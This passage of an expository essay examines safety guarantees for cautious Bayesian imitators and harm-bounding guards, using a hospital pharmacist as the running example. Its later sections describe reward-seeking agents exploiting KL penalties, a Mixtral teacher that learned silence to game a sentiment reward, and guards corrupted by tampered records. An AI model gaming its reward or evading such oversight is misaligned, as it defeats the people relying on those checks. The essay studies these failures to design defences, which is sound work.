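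In the pharmacy, a designer could build these pairs deliberately. Suppose the class contains J descriptions of how the pharmacist treats all other orders. Each appears twice, once with the rule that she always refuses daily methotrexate and once with the rule that she always approves it. The approving version starts with K times the weight of its twin, where K is at least 1. Nothing she does can change that ratio until she decides an order for daily methotrexate. It follows that at least one refusing hypothesis stays in the top set if α is no more than

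1 / (JK + 1).

If there are a million descriptions and K is 1,000, an α of 10⁻¹⁰ is small enough, and the imitator is certain to query her about the first such order. None of the descriptions has to be correct, as long as at least one gives a nonzero probability to everything she does. But the designer has to know in advance which kinds of order need pairs.

Cohen's reply relies on a similarly thorough search. Cohen conceded that a less exhaustive way of generating hypotheses might miss the benign version of a good description, and did not claim to have a method that reliably includes it. Demski found the argument new and was unsure what to make of it. Demski worried that, without realizability, hypotheses can keep overtaking one another forever, so keeping any fixed number of top hypotheses doesn't guarantee that a benign one stays among them. Cohen answered that a real system runs for a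 finite time, and that whichever hypothesis is best at the end can't have fallen too far behind earlier, so a small enough α would have kept it in the top set. This is true, but a designer has to choose α at the start.

Demski's example shows that the theorem's protection doesn't automatically extend to approximate hypotheses. Cohen's reply shows that the protection fails only if the benign twins are also missing or have very little weight. Neither estimated how often that would happen with a real person.

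### Whether she decides differently when called

Even a hypothesis that fits all her recorded decisions may not describe how she would have worked without the imitator. In Theorem 5, Cohen and colleagues require that neither the demonstrator nor her surroundings react to who chose an action, a condition they call fairness. They argue that if the world treated the same action differently depending on who chose it, it would be unclear what imitation accomplishes.

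Theorems 1 and 2 don't require fairness. The record of queries is part of the history, so a hypothesis can describe a pharmacist who becomes more careful after several queries in a row. The imitator then learns how she behaves when it queries her, which may differ from how she behaves when she handles every order.

A pharmacist who knows that the software calls her only when it is unsure could easily break the assumption. She might look harder at those orders, or be out of practice because she sees so few. Doctors might also check their own orders less carefully once they notice that most get through in a second. The pharmacist might let through only one daily methotrexate order in a million when she checks every order. If she lets through one in 10,000 when a query interrupts other work, her yearly risk rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³.

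Demski raised the same problem with self-driving cars. A good driver might crash if the car handed over control while they were sipping coffee. Cohen suggested warning the driver a few moments ahead, so that the car records and copies an alert driver. A hospital could similarly send the pharmacist the patient's full record and give her time to read it. Demski also asked whether the theory assumed that the computer did not influence the person it imitates. Cohen accepted that the theory concerns a fair demonstrator, but argued that the computer would not be among the most important causes of a person's behaviour. That seems reasonable if the imitator queries the pharmacist once a day, but less so if answering its queries has become her whole job.

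Demski considered it a deal-breaker that malign hypotheses can influence when the imitator asks for help. They might trigger a request when the demonstrator will answer poorly or when the request itself does harm. Cohen replied that a malign hypothesis can force only one query by predicting wrongly, because the demonstrator's choice then refutes it. But this assumes that she answers that query well.

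### When the prior is only somewhat wrong

Some theorems do put a price on a wrong prior. With d again the total variation distance, now between the correct prior and the wrong one, H the number of decisions and B the largest gap in average reward between two actions, the bound in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* on the reward that posterior sampling loses is

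2H²dB.

The paper also constructs priors for which the loss really is of this order.

The bound can't support the hospital's claim because it is itself an average over people drawn from the correct prior. For one known pharmacist, the correct prior puts all its weight on her, so d is 1 − w, which is almost 1, and the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss. The theorem also covers only algorithms whose action probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the posterior. The cautious imitator violates this condition by design, because a tiny change in a hypothesis's weight can move the hypothesis across the threshold for the top set and change the query probability from 0 to 1.

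*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that relies on a trained model to predict the results of its actions. It shows that the model's errors add at most √(AL/2) to the average loss per decision, where A is the number of actions and L is the model's excess prediction error for one action over a whole run. Unlike the previous bound, this one doesn't get worse as the run gets longer, but it doesn't improve either, because an action that the model rules out at the start produces no data that could correct the model. Likewise, when the imitator in the pharmacy approves an order without asking, it gets no data that could correct it. If the model gives a probability of zero to something that can happen, L is infinite and the bound is uninformative, so it doesn't help with a missing hypothesis. *Contextual Thompson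 Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) has a similar lasting penalty.

Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, consider a prior that fits a population but is confidently wrong about one individual. In their example, a doctor chooses among eight doses of a chemotherapy drug. The prior assigns 80% probability to a dose that is wrong for this patient and divides the rest equally among the other seven. Shufaro et al. prove a lower bound on the loss incurred in finding the right dose with 99% confidence, for any learner that favours the options it considers more probable. This bound equals the loss from about 30 treatment cycles at a dose one step from the right one, but the course has only 12 cycles.

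The number of cycles needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against the truth. The prior in the example favours the wrong dose over the right one by 28 to 1, and raising those odds to ten million to 1 would increase the number of cycles only from 30 to about 69. This is encouraging when the learner can survive its mistakes, but the pharmacist's patients can't survive even one wrong approval of daily methotrexate.

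Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the class contains only a close approximation to the demonstrator. They think it plausible that if the best approximation rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a reason for doubt. They study learners that choose the model under which the recorded decisions are most probable, the kind of model that Bayes' rule also comes to favour. If the best model in the class differs from the person by ε², on a standard measure of distance between probabilities of whole sequences, the model the learner chooses can differ by an amount proportional to ε² times the length of the sequence. With ε² at 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 decisions, that product is 1, so even a very good approximation may guarantee nothing.

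Rohatgi and colleagues show that another method avoids this growth but requires an impractical amount of computation. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can entirely avoid the growth for one simple family of models. Their learners never decline to act, so the result doesn't refute the guess about the cautious imitator.

### Networks that share a mistake

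A hospital that can't compute the posterior exactly might train ten neural networks on the pharmacist's record, from different random starting points, and ask her whenever they disagree. If each network had an independent 50% chance of wrongly predicting that she approves daily methotrexate, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in 1,000. With fourteen networks, it would be below one in 10,000.

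But the networks learn from the same record with the same training method. If the record contains no order for daily methotrexate, they may all fill the gap in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that something they share makes every network wrong, the chance that they all fail together is at least 1%, even with a million networks.

Demski argued that uncertainty about whether a training method produces a safe system is "probably almost entirely correlated" between runs. Using several versions of one network saved during training would be even worse, because they would resemble one another more closely. Cohen agreed that repeating the training a vast number of times wouldn't help much, but thought that any method capable of reaching general intelligence would have to generate diverse hypotheses along the way, so the remaining problem would be to extract them. Both positions rest on argument,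 not measurements, so an assessor shouldn't accept a calculation that multiplies the networks' error rates together unless the designer has tested whether their errors are independent.

### Signs of a missing hypothesis

An assessor can test for a missing hypothesis by checking whether the person keeps making decisions that are improbable under every hypothesis in the class. This requires a rival prediction rule from outside the class, such as one that predicts each decision from her last 20 on similar orders. If some hypothesis in the class is exactly true, then by the same reasoning as for Theorem 2, the chance that the rival ever assigns her decisions so far at least k times the probability that the true hypothesis does is at most 1/k. So if the rival assigns them at least 10,000 times the probability that any hypothesis in the class does, either the true hypothesis is missing or an event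 with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance has occurred.

This test can work quickly. For example, the pharmacist might approve 90% of some orders before reading a guideline and 10% afterwards, while the class contains only fixed probabilities. If the rival uses the correct probabilities and the date of the change, it typically reaches a factor of 10,000 after about 13 decisions on each side of that date. It needs more decisions if it has to infer the probabilities and the date.

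Other signs are less conclusive, because each has an innocent explanation that the assessor should check.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The leading hypothesis keeps changing after hundreds of her decisions | Several hypotheses make almost the same predictions |
| The query rate stops falling, or rises again | New kinds of order have started to arrive |
| Her decisions vary with something no hypothesis uses, such as the hour | Different orders arrive at different hours |
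| A hypothesis added later immediately takes most of the weight | The designer fitted it to the same decisions |

All these signs depend on decisions she makes herself. In the penicillin example, the surviving hypothesis predicts every one of those decisions perfectly, so none of the signs appears in time. Random queries would help a little. Cohen suggested, for a different purpose, a one-in-a-million chance of a query at every step, but with 10,000 orders a year that would produce about one query a century. A 1% chance would produce about 100 a year, enough to reveal a gradual change in how she treats common orders. The first order for daily methotrexate would still have a 99% chance of going through without her seeing it, so somebody has to ask her about such an order before a real one arrives.

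## Collecting evidence about the person herself

An assessor can learn more from asking the pharmacist a single question than from watching her work for years. Suppose the assessor starts with the designer's weights in the thousand-orders class, where the imitator that never queries has an average risk of 10⁻⁴. The assessor then watches her approve 600 different kinds of order, each of which eliminates one refusing hypothesis. The remaining 400 have a total weight of 400 × 10⁻⁷, so the average risk falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Watching her approve another 10,000 orders of the same 600 kinds would change nothing, because every remaining hypothesis already assigns those approvals probability 1.

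If she refuses daily methotrexate and it isn't among the 600 kinds, her own risk is still 1. The weight of the hypothesis that describes her has risen by only 0.006%, and dividing the new average by that weight gives an uninformative bound of about 400. If the assessor asks about daily methotrexate and she refuses it, her answer rules out every other hypothesis in the class.

The choice of questions matters even more under the pharmacy manager's prior, which put nearly all of a 2% chance of a refusal on 100 high-risk kinds. If none of the 600 kinds the assessor asks about is high-risk, the average risk stays at about 2%. If the assessor asks about the 100 high-risk kinds instead, and she approves them all, the average risk falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Her answers in an interview may differ from what she does at the end of a shift, so the hospital could also put simulated orders for invented patients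 into her queue.

Cohen and colleagues give an informal argument about how quickly early demonstrations help. Suppose the imitator begins with N queries in a row, and the designer treats the posterior after them as a new prior. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, her choice nearly doubles the weight w of the true hypothesis. Twenty such choices would multiply w by about a million, and the designer could then raise α by the same factor. When α is scaled in proportion to w, the bound on queries grows as the fourth power of 1/w, so these changes would divide the bound by about 10²⁴.

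In their unfavourable case, many hypotheses each disagree with the true one at a single step, and that step is different for each. Each demonstration then eliminates only one hypothesis, so the weight on the true hypothesis barely rises. The thousand-orders class behaves like this until an order for daily methotrexate arrives.

Even a fast rise in the true rule's weight doesn't show how she treats kinds of order that nobody has seen her decide. In the class of all 2 to the power 1,000 rules, seeing her decide a new kind of order doubles that weight each time, yet the imitator still has to ask about the last kind.

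### Trials without a failure

The assessor could also test the imitator directly. In a shadow trial, the pharmacist decides every order while the software records what the imitator would have done. If the imitator fails independently with probability p on each order, its chance of getting through n orders without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The 95% limit of 3/n for a run of safe pharmacists therefore also applies to a run of correct orders. Supporting a claim that the imitator fails on fewer than one in a million orders would take about three million orders without a failure.

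After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a system handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports a failure probability below one in 1,000. They add that this assumes the tests represent real use and that whoever checks the results never misses a failure.

The hospital needs far more than that. If it handles 10,000 orders a year, a yearly risk of one in 10,000 means a risk of one in 100 million per order. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 300 million orders, or 30,000 years of the pharmacist's work. A thirty-year career contains only 300,000 orders. Even if the imitator matched her on every one, the 95% upper bound on the risk would be 10⁻⁵ per order, which allows a yearly risk of nearly 10%.

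A shadow trial would do much better than this in the thousand-orders class, because every kind of order arrives at least once a year and one year would expose any refusal. In a real hospital, though, a dangerous combination of drug, dose and patient might arrive only once in a decade. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

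Their paper concerns systems such as aircraft controls, for which regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They show that if an observer starts with a particular kind of ignorance about the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing, the observer should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing. Reaching an even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

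Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer must already be about 46% confident before the test, which then raises that confidence to 50%.

Shadow trials have two further problems. The imitator sees all of the pharmacist's decisions during the trial, but afterwards sees only her answers to queries, so the trial tests a better-informed imitator than the one the hospital will use. Orders also arrive in clusters, for instance when a doctor rewrites one that the pharmacist has refused, so they aren't independent trials. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*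 that small departures from independence can greatly affect what an assessor may claim.

### Using the worst prior the assessor can't exclude

An assessor usually has some evidence besides the trial, such as a review of the code, but rarely enough to state a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few probabilities, updates every prior consistent with them on the trial results, and reports the worst answer.

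Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, ask the assessor for only one number, the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault. In the pharmacy, P would be the probability that the imitator never approves an order that the pharmacist would refuse and that would do irreversible harm. The assessor does not have to estimate how often a faulty imitator would fail. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that, after a trial without failures, the worst prior puts all the remaining probability, 1 − P, on a single failure rate.

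Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the imitator has no such fault, and it then completes a one-year shadow trial of 10,000 orders without a failure. Let s be the chance that a faulty imitator would get through a year. If next year also brings 10,000 orders, the probability of a failure in it is

(1 − P) × s × (1 − s) / (P + (1 − P) × s).

The numerator is the probability that the imitator is faulty, survives the trial and then fails. The denominator is the probability that it survives the trial. With P at 0.9, the result is largest when s is about 0.49, which corresponds to one dangerous approval in about 14,000 orders. It peaks there because an imitator that fails much more often would probably have failed in the trial, and one that fails much less often would probably survive next year too. The worst-case risk for next year is therefore 2.6%, down from 10% before the trial but still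 260 times the hospital's limit.

To reach one in 10,000 after a one-year trial, the assessor would need to start with about 99.96% confidence that the imitator has no dangerous fault. An assessor who started with 90% confidence would need a trial of about 390 years.

A prior that looks cautious can give a much more optimistic answer. Suppose the assessor keeps the 90%, but assumes that a faulty imitator is equally likely to have any failure rate between 0 and 1. This prior looks cautious because it makes the faulty imitator's expected failure rate one half. But nearly all of those failure rates would have produced a failure within days, so a successful trial eliminates almost all of the 10% chance that the imitator is faulty. The risk for next year is then about 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, well within the limit. The hospital would accept the imitator under this prior and reject it under the worst one, although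 the assessor's confidence and the trial results are the same. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that the uniform prior's apparent pessimism is deceptive for this reason.

Bishop and colleagues instead assume an expert who is 99% confident that the probability of failure on each demand is at most 0.0005, and who says nothing else. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 0.0105 before any testing. It drops to 0.00057 after 50 successful demands, because even a few successes make very high failure rates improbable. But no number of successes can bring it below 0.0005, because the worst-case prior puts the whole 99% exactly on that figure. To claim a lower probability, the expert must also assert something about smaller failure rates, such as a chance that the system is perfect.

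Salako and Muhammad solve the problem for an expert who divides the possible failure rates into several ranges and gives a probability for each. They compare the result with a uniform prior that agrees with those probabilities. A 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands requires 4,602 successful tests under the uniform prior and about 39,000 to 47,000 under the worst prior, depending on the ranges. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior that gives the worst chance of surviving future demands differs from the one that gives the worst upper bound on the failure rate, a problem Xingyu Zhao and colleagues studied in 2019. An assessor who changes the claim therefore has to repeat the calculation.

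A failure during the trial would be far more damaging. If the assessor has asserted only P, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of a safe year to zero, because it proves that the imitator is faulty and nothing limits how faulty it is. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result on the grounds that when a product believed to be free of design faults fails, its maker normally withdraws it and either repairs it or finds evidence that the fault is tolerable.

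The method still requires the assessor to have good grounds for P. The theorem about the cautious imitator can supply some of them, since it limits the chance of losing the true hypothesis to α/w. Most of the remaining doubt is then about whether the class contains the pharmacist and whether the software does the calculation correctly. It is hard to be 99.96% sure of both. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where costly assessments made before operation turned out to be badly wrong.

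### From a fleet of reactors to one plant

Nuclear risk analysts often need the failure rate of a pump at one plant, where that pump has hardly ever failed. They commonly fit a distribution to the records of similar pumps at many plants, use it as the prior for this one, and update it on the plant's own record. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which Littlewood and Strigini also use for software. It has two parameters, a and b, which work roughly like a past record of a failures in b hours. After x failures in t hours at the plant, the expected failure rate changes from a/b to

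(a + x) / (b + t).

Suppose the fleet data give a = 0.5 and b = 5,000 hours, for an expected rate of one failure in 10,000 hours. If this plant's pump has run for 5,000 hours without failing, its expected rate falls by half. If it has failed three times in that time, the rate becomes 3.5 failures in 10,000 hours, and the plant's own record outweighs the fleet's. The fleet data give the analyst a reasonable starting estimate, and a bad pump's own failures soon raise it.

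This works because pumps fail often enough to leave a record. It would also work for many of the pharmacist's habits. If pharmacists differ widely over a borderline dose, a hundred of her own decisions will outweigh the national average. It doesn't work for her rarest mistakes. Suppose we estimate from national records that pharmacists make one fatal slip per million orders, and set a = 1 and b = 1,000,000. After the hospital has watched her handle 10,000 orders without a slip, her expected rate is 1 in 1,010,000. That is a change of only 1%, so the estimate still depends almost entirely on data about other pharmacists.

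The designer might offer the imitators that the same company has already built as a different fleet. Littlewood and Strigini analyse this kind of argument for software developers. If n earlier products all succeeded, and the assessor began with no idea of the success rate, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty safe imitators would give 21/22, or about 95%. The formula also assumes that the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones. An imitator of a pharmacist with unusual habits might well fall outside that population, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists.

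### Limiting the harm that averaging does to unusual people

The statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris studied what happens to such exceptions when an estimate combines a person's own record with the average of a group. Suppose each person has a true score θ, and the scores in the population follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A single measurement X of each person has a random error, also with variance 1. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is X/2, halfway between the measurement and the population mean. For a person with score θ, its expected squared error is

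1/4 + θ²/4.

This averages 1/2 over the population, compared with 1 for using X alone. But for a person with a score of 5 it is 6.5, more than six times worse than using X alone.

In 1971, Efron and Morris proposed compromises that avoid most of this harm. One moves each estimate towards the mean as before, but never by more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 1, the expected squared error can't exceed 2 for anybody, however unusual, while the average over the population rises only from 0.50 to about 0.53. In a sequel, they found the same trade-off when the statistician has to estimate the population's mean and spread from the data.

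In their best-known example, from *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris predicted baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 turns at bat. Pulling every player towards the group average cut the mean squared error by more than half. According to Swarthmore College's notes on the data, they picked the 18 players to include Roberto Clemente, whom they expected to be an outlier. Clemente started the season hitting .400. The combined estimate for him was about .29, and he then hit .346. His own record was too high by about as much as the combined estimate was too low, so a smaller adjustment would have been more accurate than either.

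*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) recounts that Efron later used the name "Clemente problem" for the question of how to "protect atypical cases from too much indirect evidence". The compromise rules are encouraging for an assessor because they show that the guarantee for unusual people may improve greatly with very little loss of average accuracy. But the rules need a measurement of the person. Clemente had batted 45 times, whereas the pharmacist may never have seen an order for daily methotrexate. Without a measurement, the estimate is the population mean, and the rules can't limit how far it moves from X because there is no X.

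### Guarantees without a prior

Some statistical methods don't need a prior. In split conformal prediction, a statistician fits a model to some of the data and measures its errors on the rest. Each new prediction is an interval wide enough to have covered, say, 95% of the held-out cases. If new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, the intervals will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, whatever that distribution is and even if the model is poor.

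Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why a patient might still object. Suppose a doctor uses such intervals to predict how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The 95% is an average over all patients who might arrive at the clinic, which statisticians call marginal coverage. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older ones. Conditional coverage is stronger because it requires the interval to have a 95% chance of being right for each patient, given that patient's age, symptoms and history.

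Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution. If no two patients have exactly the same description, the data can never rule out that the drug works quite differently for a particular patient. A method that guarantees coverage even then must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost every patient. An imitator could predict a set of answers that the pharmacist might give in the same way. The equivalent of an infinite interval would be a set containing both "approve" and "refuse", which amounts to a query.

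Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, however the group is defined. A statistician can meet it by demanding 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, at most 5% of its members would get a wrong interval. This bound comes from dividing the overall error rate by the group's share of the patients, just as dividing a prior-averaged error rate by a hypothesis's prior weight gives a bound for that hypothesis. They prove that no method can do substantially better than this wasteful solution.

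A statistician can still give a useful guarantee for groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25 or women over 60. The method then sets the width of the intervals separately for each group, using held-out cases from that group. The groups may overlap, as they would if each consisted of the patients most similar to a given one, provided that the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Under stronger assumptions, for instance that similar patients respond similarly, the intervals can approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows without limit. But such an assumption plays the same role as a prior that links one kind of order to another, and somebody has to justify it.

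The same limits apply if the cases are pharmacists, and choosing a group for the hospital's own pharmacist raises the reference class problem again.

The impossibility result doesn't cover cases that recur exactly, and the pharmacist's 1,000 kinds of order do recur. The hospital could therefore treat daily methotrexate as its own group and calibrate the imitator on her decisions about it. However, an error rate of one in 10,000 within a group requires at least 9,999 held-out cases, because with fewer the method has to include every possible answer. At ten such orders a year, collecting them would take about a thousand years. One order would be enough if the assessor could assume that she always treats daily methotrexate the same way, but the safety case would have to defend that assumption about her.

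## Bounding the risk of each action as it comes up

The hospital can't wait a thousand years for methotrexate orders, but it could check each approval when the software proposes it. In this design, one program proposes an action and a second, the guard, estimates how likely that action is to cause harm. If the estimate is too high, the guard blocks the action, and in the pharmacy it would pass the order to the pharmacist. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, points out that tests before deployment are only spot checks. A system can pass them all and still be dangerous in conditions the testers didn't try. A guard has to judge only the current order, but it must still estimate the probability of harm without knowing which hypothesis about the pharmacist is true.

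### Why the average makes a poor guard

The simplest guard averages over the hypotheses, using their posterior weights. In the thousand-orders class, the hypothesis that the pharmacist refuses only daily methotrexate keeps a weight of about 10⁻⁷ until she rules on such an order. The average probability that she would approve one is therefore 0.9999999, so the guard lets the order through. If she does refuse daily methotrexate, the true probability is zero.

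In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that a reward-seeking system can exploit this gap. They study a method that AI companies use for language models. Engineers first train a model to predict what people write, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the original predictions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(agent ‖ predictor) = Σ agent(a) × ln(agent(a) / predictor(a)),

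where the sum is over actions a. If the predictor gives an action a probability of zero, an agent that ever takes it pays an infinite penalty. A perfect copy of the pharmacist would therefore rule out everything she never does.

A Bayesian average is an imperfect copy of the person it predicts. Suppose the pharmacist never approves daily methotrexate, and the average gives approval a probability of 1%. Training a predictor reduces KL(pharmacist ‖ predictor), which here is already only 0.01. An agent that approves 1% of these orders matches the predictor exactly and incurs no penalty, although KL(agent ‖ pharmacist) is infinite. Even if the agent is certain to approve the next such order, its penalty is only ln 100, or about 4.6.

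Collecting more data about her doesn't reliably close the gap. For every hypothesis about a person, a prior that favours short programs includes a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Suppose this change adds 30 bits to the program. The variant then has about 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight, and keeps that share as long as the two agree. Once the event happens, an agent can pursue reward for the rest of its life at a total penalty of at most ln 2³⁰, or about 21. A longer record helps only because simple events happen along the way, so the variant has to wait for a more complex one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

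Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a student. The teacher was an agent that started from Mixtral's own predictions and was trained to earn more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Its total divergence from those predictions was capped at 10 or 20 per conversation. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. With a cap of 10, the teacher managed this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the cap-20 teacher's 89% of the time.

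A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour the predictor would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent's behaviour differed more from human behaviour than its penalty indicated. They concede that their models were too weak to reproduce exactly the failure the theorem describes, and the only harm here was rudeness.

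The top-set imitator avoids the problem in theory. While the truth is in the top set, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the pharmacist's, so any penalty measured against the imitator is at least as large as the same penalty measured against her.

### Using the most cautious plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) build a guard on a similar idea. Suppose several theories are equally compatible with the data and one of them is correct. A majority vote among the theories can go wrong if the correct one is in the minority. But the highest estimate of harm among them can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate, so a guard that uses it never underestimates the risk. Since almost any action is dangerous under some far-fetched theory, the guard also needs a rule for which theories to ignore.

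The first rule is for independent data, where each observation is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution. For each hypothesis, the guard multiplies the posterior weight by the probability of harm. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as its estimate. If the class is countable, its hypotheses are all distinct and the truth has positive prior weight, then after some finite number of observations the estimate is never below the true probability. By that point the true hypothesis has more posterior weight than any other, so a rival can have a larger product only by giving a higher probability of harm.

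The theorem doesn't give that number of observations, and until the guard reaches it, small details of the hypotheses can determine whether an order is blocked. Suppose "harm" means approving an order that the pharmacist would refuse. For daily methotrexate, the hypothesis that she approves everything has a product of zero. The hypothesis that she refuses it has a product of 10⁻⁷, so the guard picks that one and blocks the order. Now suppose the first hypothesis gives every order a one-in-a-million chance of refusal. Its product is about 10⁻⁶, so the guard picks it, estimates the risk at one in a million and may let the order through.

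Data from the pharmacy aren't independent anyway, because each block changes which orders she sees and what the doctors write next. With dependent data, the true hypothesis may never come to dominate. Bengio and colleagues rely instead on the result behind the top-set imitator, that the posterior weight of the truth has a probability of at most δ of ever falling below δ times its prior weight w. From this they derive two bounds. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every action the guard ever judges. The weaker one is

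true probability of harm ≤ max (posterior weight of h × probability of harm under h) / (δw),

where the maximum is over all hypotheses h. With w at 10⁻⁷ and δ at 10⁻⁴, the divisor is 10⁻¹¹. If the leading hypothesis gives an order a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the bound is about 100,000 and therefore uninformative.

The stronger bound is the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the top set gives. If α is less than δw, the true probability of harm is no higher than this bound. If every hypothesis in the set gives an ordinary order a one-in-a-million risk, the bound is one in a million. For the first order for daily methotrexate, the bound is 1, and the guard passes the order to the pharmacist.

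This guarantee is weight-dependent, like the top-set imitator's, so it can support a claim about the hospital's own pharmacist if the designer defines harm in terms of her. Bengio and colleagues allow harm to be any yes-or-no event that each hypothesis assigns a probability. If the designer defines harm as the patient's death, the hypotheses have to be about pharmacology, and the guarantee is no longer about what the pharmacist would refuse.

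The assessor also has to convert the bound on each action into a bound on the year. If the guard lets an order through only when its estimate is at most c, and T orders arrive, the yearly risk is at most

α/w + T × c.

With 10,000 orders and half of the hospital's limit set aside for α/w, c has to be 5 × 10⁻⁹. If even one hypothesis in the top set gave every order a one-in-a-million chance of harm, every order would then go to the pharmacist. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution first among their open problems. They also ask how to stop the program that proposes actions from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

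Mistaken records can corrupt the guard too. Suppose one hypothesis counts deaths that a drug caused, and another counts deaths recorded as caused by the drug. The two agree while the records are accurate. If someone wrongly records a death from the drug as a death from infection, the second hypothesis predicts the record correctly and the first loses weight. The guard would gradually learn to ignore deaths that nobody attributes to a drug. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a small enough α, both hypotheses probably stay in the top set until the first such failure. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guard can try to block the first attempt at tampering.

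### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guards in a simulated game. In each episode, an agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions, each with a random list of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features earn a point, and the reward is the number of points plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and the agent dies. The threshold is about the average reward of the best action in a typical episode, so the most rewarding actions are often the most dangerous. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible hidden lists and favours actions it expects to earn high rewards. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

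One guard used the average prediction, another used the top set, and a third used the true probability of harm, which would not be available in practice. With a strict limit on the risk of each action, the third guard almost eliminated deaths. With a limit of 10%, it allowed many, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together carry a 93% chance of death.

The top-set guard's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. For values in between, it performed much like the guard that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

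The cautious guard's seemingly disappointing result comes from an experiment that couldn't test its main advantage. The simulation drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. Over 10,000 such draws, the average prediction is as well calibrated as possible. The two guards should differ most when the prior gives very little weight to the true hypothesis, but here every list had the same weight. An assessor would learn more from a version that fixes one hidden list, gives it a prior weight of one in a million and counts the deaths for that list alone.

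A second test shows how an average can hide the dangerous cases. Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose actions at random, without a guard or any deaths, and checked how often the top-set estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees that this happens with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is about 90% when α is 10⁻⁴ and uninformative when α is above 1/1,024. For large α, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the safer actions. For actions whose true probability of harm was 50%, a large α usually made the estimate too low.

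### Making the agent afraid to lose what it has

The guards so far judge actions that some other program proposes. Another option is to make the agent itself avoid anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reward-seeking agent that can hand control to a mentor, whose role is much like the demonstrator's. The agent builds a set of models of its world, adding them from most to least probable until they cover a share β of the posterior. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across that set.

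For any event that has never happened, its class includes a model that matches the true world until the event and then gives zero reward forever. The record can't count against this model before the event happens. If the model is among those the agent keeps, causing the event looks worthless. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world and c is the weight of the zero-reward model divided by w. If w is 10⁻⁶ and c is 10⁻³, the designer has to set β within 10⁻¹³ of 1 to meet the hospital's limit. This is another weight-dependent guarantee, although w now belongs to a description of the whole environment.

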